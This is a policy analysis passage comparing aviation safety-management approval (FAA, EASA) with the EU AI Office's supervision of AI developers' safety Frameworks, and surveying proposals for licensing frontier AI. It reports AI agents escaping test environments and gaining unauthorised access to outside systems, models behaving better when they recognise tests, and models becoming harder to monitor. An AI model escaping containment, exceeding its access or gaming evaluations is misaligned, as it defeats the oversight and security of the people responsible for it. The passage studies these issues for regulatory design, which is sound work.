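For manufacturers, the FAA kept the implementation plan it had used with airlines. The rule covers firms that hold, or are licensed to use, a type certificate (approval of a design) and also hold a production certificate (permission to build to that design). It also covers American designers that license their design to another manufacturer.

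The preamble is unclear about whether the FAA must approve the plan before issuing a production certificate. In one place the agency refers to an "FAA-approved implementation plan", but in another it assures applicants that submitting the plan is all Part 5 requires of them before they can receive the certificate.

Sections 5.11 to 5.19 of the rule require existing manufacturers, new applicants and designers that license their designs to submit the plan "for FAA approval", so the agency can't simply file it. But none of these sections requires the FAA to approve the plan before issuing a production certificate. A new applicant has 36 months from the day it submits the plan to implement its SMS. Under the 2023 proposal, it would have had one year from the day the FAA approved the plan.

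A new manufacturer can therefore receive its certificate and begin production while the FAA is still considering its plan. The word "approval" is accurate in that the agency is meant to make a decision. The 2015 rule set a date by which the FAA had to approve airlines' plans, but the new sections set no deadline. They also don't explain what happens if the agency rejects a plan. Presumably the firm has to revise it while its 36 months continue to run.

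The FAA approves the firm's plan for its SMS, but the rules do not require it to accept the finished system. Under section 5.19, the plan describes the policies, processes and procedures by which the firm will meet Part 5. It must be based on a summary of the firm's activities, products, working environment, staff and facilities. The FAA requires this summary so that manufacturers apply their SMS to design as well as production. The firm must be able to show, on request, that it has implemented the SMS according to the plan or will do so. An approved plan gives inspectors something specific to hold the firm to, which a charter operator's declaration does not.

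New manufacturers therefore get more time than new charter companies. A charter company needs an SMS before certification, but an engine maker can hold a production certificate for almost three years before its SMS is complete. The engine maker must still describe its organisation and how it manages quality to obtain the certificate. The FAA defended the later deadline mainly as a way to give new manufacturers the same amount of time as existing ones.

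Most manufacturers' comments were about time too. Pratt & Whitney, Piper and Gulfstream were among those asking for six to 12 months to write the plan and 24 to 48 months to implement the system. The FAA gave them six months for the plan and 36 for the system. EASA warned that a later deadline could delay American compliance with Annex 19, as European manufacturers had to finish by March 2025. Congress had wanted manufacturers with both certificates to adopt an SMS within four years of the 2020 Act, by December 2024. The FAA's deadline for existing firms is almost two and a half years after that.

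Two industry associations also asked the FAA to let some new applicants submit their plans a year after receiving the production certificate. The FAA refused, saying that developing a plan "need not be complex". That is reasonable if the plan is only a schedule with a list of procedures, but approval of such a plan should then give people only limited confidence.

Manufacturers that hold both certificates for the same product must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential safety reports every six months. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association, a trade body, objected that it was unclear what, if anything, the agency was supposed to do with the summaries. The FAA replied that Congress required it to collect them, so aviation also has a case in which the regulator simply receives documents.

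### The voluntary programme

The FAA also runs a programme for firms that want an SMS but are not required to have one. It began in 2007 as a pilot project, mainly for airlines, and in 2015 became the SMS Voluntary Program, based on Part 5. In October 2023 it had 72 participants, including 45 charter operators and 24 repair stations. Another 30 firms were in a parallel programme for designers and manufacturers, and the FAA had accepted the systems of five of them.

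The FAA has told charter operators with an accepted voluntary SMS that their letters from the programme remain valid. Like other charter operators, they have until 28 May 2027 to meet the new requirements, which make an SMS compulsory. The letter doesn't replace the duty to comply, so they still have to compare the SMS that the agency has already examined with the current Part 5 and fill any gaps. The FAA takes the same view of systems that another organisation has certified, including those built to ICAO's standard.

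Firms with no legal duty to have an SMS had to update theirs by 28 May 2025 to stay in the programme, which used to offer them the FAA's acceptance. They now submit a declaration to the FAA that they comply with Part 5, and inspectors then check the system during regular oversight.

American repair stations have a particular reason to join the voluntary programme, because they could need an SMS to keep their European customers even though the FAA doesn't require one. ICAO's standard applies to repair stations, and EASA, the NTSB and several unions urged the FAA to include them in the 2024 rule. The FAA left them out, saying it was still collecting data on whether the benefits would justify the costs. But many American stations work on European aircraft under an agreement between the EU and the United States, and EASA proposed adding an SMS requirement to that agreement. Under the draft described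 in the FAA's FAQ, stations could meet the requirement by taking part in the voluntary programme, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025 for those that already held European approval.

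## The EU AI Office: frameworks received without a decision

An American charter company sends the FAA only a declaration that it complies, whereas signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office their whole Framework. The Office therefore starts with far more to read than the FAA does, but it has no duty to tell the developer what it thinks.

### From creation to notification

The first of the Code's ten commitments covers the Framework. Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting, describe adopting the Framework as three steps: creating, implementing and updating it. Notifying the AI Office is a separate duty, so a signatory can finish adopting a Framework before the Office has seen it.

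The Framework must state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the developer's decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. Under the Code, a government therefore has a say in that decision only to the extent that the developer has provided for one. The signatory must also describe how it will determine that an updated Framework is "confirmed". The signatory does the confirming itself, so one firm might require a board vote and another a senior executive's signature.

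Implementation continues for as long as the developer works on the model. Besides its quick tests, the developer carries out a full assessment before launch, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. A signatory may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The Code therefore requires a decision before launch, as European law does before a new airline's first flight, but under the Code the developer makes that decision itself.

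In its yearly review of the Framework, the developer must consider how its models will change over the next 12 months and record any times it failed to follow the Framework, and why. It must do the review early if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined the Framework, such as a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one.

A supervisor would probably be most interested in the record of lapses, which is the counterpart of the turboprop airline's audit of its bag counts. But the notification duty covers the Framework and its updates, and doesn't mention the review. Each update must come with a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed, so the Office may learn of a lapse that led to a change, but it would probably have to ask about any others. Signatories must keep track of their main risk decisions so that they can answer such questions,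 though they needn't compile the material until the Office requests it.

### A launch on 1 March

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of a model that meets the threshold for systemic risk. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. After confirming the Framework, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

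Suppose a developer writing its first Framework notifies the Commission on Monday 4 January 2027 and plans to launch the model on Monday 1 March.

| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Notifies the Commission of the model | Owes no decision on the Framework |
| By 1 February | Confirms its Framework | Has no part in the confirmation |
| By 8 February | Gives the Office unredacted access to the Framework | Receives it and owes no reply |
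| 1 March | Launches the model and, by then, gives the Office the Model Report | Receives it and owes no reply |
| By 22 March | Gives the Office the full Model Report, if it has used the permitted delay | Must consider the developer to be acting in good faith for the delay to apply |

The four-week limit sets the confirmation date here, because the two-week limit alone would have allowed the developer to wait until 15 February. The Office has the Framework for three weeks before the launch. If the developer launched on 1 February instead, it would have to confirm the Framework by 18 January and give access by 25 January, so the Office could have as little as one week with it before the launch. By comparison, a new European airline has to supply its operations manual at least 60 days before it starts flying.

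Even 60 days would change little by themselves, because the Code doesn't require the developer to wait for the Office's answer before launching, or set a deadline for that answer. If the Office's staff read the Framework on 9 February and thought the risk tiers far too lax, they could tell the developer so. The developer would take a legal risk by ignoring them, but it would not need their permission to launch.

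The timetable is different for a developer's second or third model, because by then the Office may have had the Framework for a year and only the updates are new to it. Between launches, the Office can learn a developer's methods well, which an authority that looked only at the first version could not do.

The Model Report is more useful for judging a particular launch. The developer must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and the Office can request more. The developer also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. An official could therefore check some of the developer's conclusions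 against the supporting material, but may not receive it until launch day.

A developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, which in the example moves the date from 1 March to 22 March. To do so, it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any information the Office needs about wider changes in systemic risk. The Office must also consider the developer to be acting in good faith. Unusually, the Office's opinion here changes what the signatory may do, but that opinion concerns the developer's honesty rather than the model's risks. An unfavourable opinion only makes the full report due sooner and does not stop the launch.

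### Changes after the first version

An updated Framework may apply before the Office has it. Suppose the developer decides to raise the level of capability at which it must add a particular safeguard. It confirms the change on Monday 12 April and starts working under the new version that day. The Office need not have access until 19 April. An airline in the EU would need its authority's approval before changing its safety policy.

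The same thing might happen just before a launch. If the developer confirmed an update on Friday 26 February and launched on 1 March, it would have until 5 March to show the Office the version under which it had launched. The two-week limit for confirming "the Framework" may rule this out, but the Code doesn't settle whether that limit applies to later updates.

If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update to its Model Report, it must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The deadline for sending the updated report to the Office is still five business days after confirmation. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will follow within a month.

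The public sees much less than this. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and they may leave out commercial secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. Outsiders may therefore have only a summary from which to judge whether the Office should have objected to a Framework.

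### Where the EU does make a judgement

The EU has formally assessed the Code itself. Article 56(6) of the AI Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether a code of practice covers developers' obligations under the Act and to publish the result. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* gives the article's original wording. The Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the Board reached the same conclusion. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the Commission left room for later monitoring and changes.

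This assessment shows that the Code deals with the right obligations. It doesn't show whether a particular developer has met them, just as ICAO's adoption of a standard doesn't show that an airline complies with it. Article 56(6) also allows the Commission to approve a code formally and give it general validity throughout the EU, but that approval would cover only the Code, not the Frameworks that developers write under it. Because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, the Office could in principle find that a signatory had kept to the Code and still breached the Act.

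Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* (2025) notes that developers outside the Code have to prove their compliance. Under Article 55(2), if the developer of a model with systemic risk relies on neither a code nor a harmonised European standard, it must demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance for the Commission to assess. EASA's rule on alternative means of compliance also requires an assessment but, unlike Article 55(2), makes a certified airline wait for approval before using its alternative.

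So the Act expressly provides for the Commission to assess Meta's arrangements, because Meta didn't sign the Code, but not a signatory's Framework. This makes more sense if one thinks of the Code as a method the EU has already examined, so a developer following it doesn't have to defend the method again. The Commission relies on supervision to check whether the developer really follows the Code. In its guidelines, as Christoph (2026) describes them in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission promises signatories more trust. Developers outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

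### What the Office can do afterwards

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply, add safeguards or, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph notes that the Commission can also make a developer's own promises legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could hurt a developer more than having a document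 rejected, but the Office must establish that something is wrong before it can stop a model, whereas an aviation authority can withhold a certificate until the airline shows that everything is in order.

### The reasons for this design

The Code's recitals don't explain why there is no approval step, though several of their principles are consistent with leaving one out. The Commission has given its own reasons for wanting developers to sign the Code.

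Some of the reasons for not requiring approval are about delay and cost. The Code allows a late Model Report expressly "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", so the drafters evidently didn't want paperwork to hold up launches. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that when the Commission received the final text in July 2025, it promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other developers would have. Waiting for approval would have added to the burden, though it might have increased legal certainty, since a developer with an approved Framework would know that the AI Office considered it adequate.

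Signatories also recognise in one recital that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". If a developer can show that another approach works at least as well and more efficiently, the recital treats this as an advance that others should consider adopting. An authority that approved Frameworks in detail might discourage such changes, because each one could need a new approval. This is a good argument against fixing a method in advance, but a weaker one against stating that the authority has no objection for now, which is roughly what ICAO means by acceptance.

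Another recital calls for continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before launch. A decision on one version of a Framework would then soon be out of date, particularly if the developer changed its models every few months. Scrutiny is also meant to be proportionate to the risk, which is easier if the Office can choose what to examine closely.

Another reason for not approving or rejecting Frameworks may be to encourage candour. The AI Office is to treat signatories' statements about future plans as subject to change, and a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The airline's promise not to punish the loader for an honest mistake has the same purpose. A developer might write a more guarded Framework if it expected an official to approve or reject every sentence, though the Office's power to impose fines could have that effect anyway.

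Another reason is probably that the AI Act doesn't require a licence for a general-purpose model, and a voluntary code could hardly impose that requirement. The drafters could have asked signatories to promise to wait for the Office's answer, but a developer that disliked the promise could have declined to sign the Code, and the Act would not have made it wait either.

One of the Code's stated objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess whether signatories comply. The drafters therefore expected the Office to use the documents, though they didn't require it to announce a decision. Some evidence of how the Office uses them has been available since August 2026.

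### What the Office has done since August 2026

The EU AI Office said in an FAQ that it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and could also use formal powers if a dialogue didn't resolve its concerns, according to a summary in WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

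The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models.

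Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that one group of requests, about safety, went to about ten firms with the most advanced models. The other, about copyright and training data, went to about 20 firms. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports these figures in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but that looks like the total for both groups, since a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives more than 30 overall. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

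The safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55, which contains the obligations a Framework is meant to help them meet.

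A Framework and Model Report should already contain much of this information. The Office may still have had good reasons to ask for it. Article 91 applies to developers whether or not they have signed the Code, and a common set of questions makes their answers easier to compare. The Code also requires only a "high-level description" of processes in the Framework, so an official might not learn from it how a particular test environment works.

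The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether the firms had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but also explains that under the Act's separate procedure for AI systems, a firm doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. The doubt has had no practical effect so far, because all the firms have replied. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists this on 9 November and said the Commission was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

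By then the Office had contacted two of the firms again. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 6 November the Office asked both firms how many such incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked how the firms had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

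The Code gives incidents like these as examples of reasons to review a Framework early. If OpenAI or Anthropic had changed its Framework as a result, the Office should have received the new version and its changelog within five business days. The Office may have asked about changed practices because the changelogs didn't explain enough, because the firms had made changes outside their Frameworks, or because they hadn't updated the Frameworks at all, but the published reports don't show which.

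Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports from developers but still lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, as the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. A Framework has the same weakness as an incident report, because a developer can't describe a failure in its safeguards that it hasn't noticed. Reading the Framework more carefully would not help the Office much in finding such failures.

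In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' "self-declarations". They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were choices. The point about disclosure is too strong for signatories of the Code of Practice, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and keep a record of their key decisions for the Office, though the Office has to know which decisions to ask about.

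The incidents have also raised a legal question about how much of a Framework the Office can enforce. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover models under test. A Commission official, quoted in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* on the Italian site Punto Informatico, accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Signatories have also promised to manage risks during development, so their Frameworks should cover test environments. If the lawyers are right, though, a developer could break that part of its Framework without breaching the Act, and the Office might have no power to act on it.

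A Euronews story comes closest to reporting a verdict on a developer's documents. Constantin, who had not independently verified the story, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents, which the Office found insufficient before it sent its requests. The account does not identify those documents as Frameworks.

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published a response to any signatory's Framework, though it may have commented privately in its dialogues with developers. Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms in August 2023, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that information requests always come first and that investigations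 could follow.

Developers can't safely treat the Office's silence as approval, even after a year. Acceptance by silence, in ICAO's sense, usually depends on a set period passing without a response, and the Code doesn't set one.

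## Whether AI safety frameworks should need approval: the proposals and the objections

Some researchers, politicians and developers want the authority to make a decision before a developer goes ahead, instead of staying silent. They differ on whether it should approve the developer, the Framework or each model.

| What the authority approves | The question it answers | Nearest thing in aviation |
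| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | May this firm build or release very capable models at all? | An airline's operating certificate |
| The Framework | Does this firm have a satisfactory way of judging and controlling risk? | An accepted SMS |
| A model or training run | May the firm train or release this particular model? | A type certificate for an aircraft design |

The public would learn little about any one model from the approval of a Framework, just as an accepted SMS doesn't show that an airline's turboprops are well designed. Most proposals for AI concern the developer or the model, so support for approving Frameworks has to be inferred from them.

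### Proposals for licences and prior approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes two kinds of licence. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new model widely. It would need a development licence earlier, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. To get a development licence, it might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. A Framework covers many of the same measures, so a development licence could depend on something like a Framework, as an airline's certificate depends on its SMS. The paper concedes that such measures could have been too burdensome for developers of the systems of 2023.

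US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something close to the European aviation model. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that under their proposal, a developer would get a licence only if it maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and regulators could audit applicants. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also spoke to the Senate in favour of licensing.

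Later proposals rely more on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A Framework describes how a developer will judge its models, whereas a safety case argues that one of them is safe enough, so it is more like the Code's Model Report. A safety case doesn't have to involve an authority. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

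*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes increasing government oversight of training runs in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. As the risks grew, regulators might require a safety case for each run, with evidence on the model's expected capabilities, the firm's security and its plans for testing. Eventually, developers might need approval before starting a run, as firms already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

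*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval to train a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or provide access to it through an online interface. It argues that such requirements would be constitutional in the United States even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the approval procedure would give developers enough legal safeguards.

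### Why a later penalty may not be enough

Supporters of prior approval argue that some harms can't be put right afterwards. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, compares AI with a chemical plant. If the plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims, but no fund could make up for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers themselves warn of. The article therefore calls for licensing, independent testing before deployment and a legal power to halt dangerous work.

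The EU's power to recall a model is also weaker if the developer has published the weights, because the developer can withdraw its own copy but can't retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

Developers also have a conflict of interest. CSET cites assessments of leading AI firms which found that almost none had defined how much risk they would accept. A firm without a limit can put off deciding what is tolerable until a finished model is ready for release and competitors are close behind. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to choose their criteria in advance. But a developer could still choose lax criteria and follow them, which is the fault that approval of the Framework would be best at catching.

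Approving only finished models would also miss harm done before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an authority that ruled only on releases would have had nothing to decide before then. It would have had a decision to make if OpenAI had needed approval for its Framework or for work on the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that a frontier training run is long and expensive, and that firms do a good deal of planning and checking first. An outside review could use some of that work, though it might still delay the run.

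### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, after its agents had escaped their test environments more than once, OpenAI itself called for developers to be required to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Ideally, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an aspiration and doubts that the field can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

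OpenAI doesn't specify who would impose the requirement, and the people it names to approve the documentation are its own managers. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which includes a separate risk estimate. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors must get enough access to check it.

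Three vetoes and a written dissent are more than many firms would impose on themselves. But all three managers work for the company that wants the model, and 卜 mentions no regulator among the approvers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that managers at one level don't hold all the vetoes.

By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore has a demanding internal sign-off, but no outside authority whose role is to accept the result, as there is in aviation.

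[To check before publication: the accounts of Coglianese's work and of California's SB 813 come from the author's own knowledge, and the account of Illinois's SB 315 comes from lawyers' summaries rather than the statute.]

### Firms know their own hazards

The main theoretical case for leaving more of the judgement to firms comes from research on management-based regulation, in which a government requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. The alternatives are to tell firms which equipment or methods to use, or to set a result, such as a limit on emissions. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They think management-based regulation works best where firms differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure. In food safety, one of their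 examples, each plant has to find the points at which its products could become contaminated, which an official writing a single rule for all plants could hardly do.

An SMS and a Framework are both forms of management-based regulation. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that this kind of regulation suits AI because AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They also argue that regulators must keep watching how firms manage their risks.

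The theory doesn't rule out approving the plan, and European aviation combines planning by firms with official approval. But approval can undermine the reason for asking the firm to plan. If a developer understands its models better than an official does, the official may insist on changes that make the Framework worse, or may approve any Framework that resembles the last one approved. Other developers will then copy the approved version.

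Requiring approval would also make frameworks harder to revise. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can recognise a test described in the Framework and behaves better when taking it. The developer should replace the test at once. If it needed permission, it might keep using the old one for weeks, or describe its tests so vaguely in the next version that it never had to ask again. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on AI regulation in the UK, argues for a regulator with real supervisory powers, but also for making sure that its requirements "don't ossify".

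The risk of freezing practice depends on how much of the Framework needs approval. An AI authority could require approval only for the most important changes, as European authorities do with airlines. Developers would then need approval for changes such as those to the risk tiers or to how launches are decided, but could replace their tests without it. This would protect less if the important weaknesses were in the tests.

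Knowing the risks best also doesn't give a firm a reason to spend enough on reducing them, particularly when most of the harm would fall on other people. And developers' knowledge has limits, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts the objection about knowledge but thinks it is weaker now. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules modelled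 on agencies such as the FAA.

### A power to stop a model, without a duty to approve it

Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that fail to meet high safety standards, but his company's detailed proposals are less like aviation regulation than that suggests. In its policy document *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and certify each year that they have done so, with civil penalties for materially false certifications. No authority would have to approve the framework, so this part of the proposal resembles the declaration that American charter operators send to the FAA, except that developers would certify every year and the public could read the framework.

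The document is more open-ended about stopping models. Under one option, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a developer skipped a required report, used an unsuitable evaluator or deployed a model that an assessment had found seriously dangerous. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal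 judge in Washington. In the EU, too, the authority has to make its case before it can stop a model.

Anthropic had recently faced a government order issued quickly and without such a procedure. In June, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the company to keep foreign nationals from using its new model, Fable 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Officials were responding to reports that users could bypass the model's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Opponents of approval can cite the episode as a warning about official discretion. Supporters can answer that the United States already has a way of blocking models, and that a published standard with a right of appeal would be fairer to developers.

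The US government has rejected a general requirement for permission to release AI models. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. In October, The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. Congress is considering stronger measures, including a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt dangerous deployments but would not require it to approve every model first.

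Another objection concerns economic growth. *From Turing to Tomorrow* takes seriously the question of why a country should impose onerous rules on a technology that may matter so much to its economy. It also reports a concern that the UK's AI Security Institute would find it harder to work with developers on the science of safety if it had regulatory powers. The paper suggests keeping the institute separate, as a source of expertise for an independent regulator.

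In Europe, even campaigners for strict supervision have focused on the powers the Commission already has. Before those powers took effect in August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, wanted officials to focus on the few most capable developers and not wait for a major incident. Officials could then examine a Framework closely without having to rule on all of them.

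### Outside auditors in place of an official decision

Independent auditors could examine a developer's Framework without making the developer wait for official approval. Mondaq reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI. Tam, in *United States*, dates the first of these to 2028 and describes them as compliance audits. Such an audit can establish whether a developer did what it had promised, but not whether the promises were good enough, which an authority would have to decide before accepting a Framework.

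California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given private bodies a larger role. The state's attorney general would have designated organisations to certify developers' models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, with this defence as the incentive to seek it.

In its policy document, Anthropic proposes evaluators who would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish their own view of the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature market for such evaluators doesn't yet exist, and that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random. Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the firms they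 assess, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

These safeguards would still require the government to decide who is fit to be an evaluator. Approving a small number of evaluators instead of every Framework could save it a lot of work, but it would then depend on the evaluators' judgement. The FAA was unwilling to depend on outside consultants in this way for SMS.

OpenAI has begun a voluntary form of outside assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's published reports,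 but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. As reported, the agreements let the assessors make their findings public but don't let them stop a training run.

### What evidence could settle

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much risk a developer should be free to impose on others, but evidence can help with three narrower disputes. The first is whether an authority can tell if a firm's system works by examining it. Supporters of approval assume it can, while sceptics expect it to learn mainly whether the firm writes good documents. The second is whether AI has a standard clear enough that different officials would reject the same Frameworks, which isn't obvious. The third is whether approval, even with a good standard and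 capable officials, would prevent enough harm to justify the delay, the staff and any blurring of responsibility between the developer and the authority.

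## Does acceptance show that a safety management system works?

Canada began requiring safety management systems (SMS) in 2005 and the United States followed ten years later, so there is now some record of what happened after authorities accepted them. Most of it comes from auditors and accident investigators, who tend to get involved after something has gone wrong. Airlines whose SMS passed inspection and then worked well are rarely the subject of long reports. The record therefore contains examples of how acceptance fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

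An authority that accepts an SMS might know that the firm has described a sensible system, that staff use the system, or that the system prevents accidents. There is fairly good evidence about documents and daily use, but very little about accidents.

### Baggage errors at Southwest Airlines

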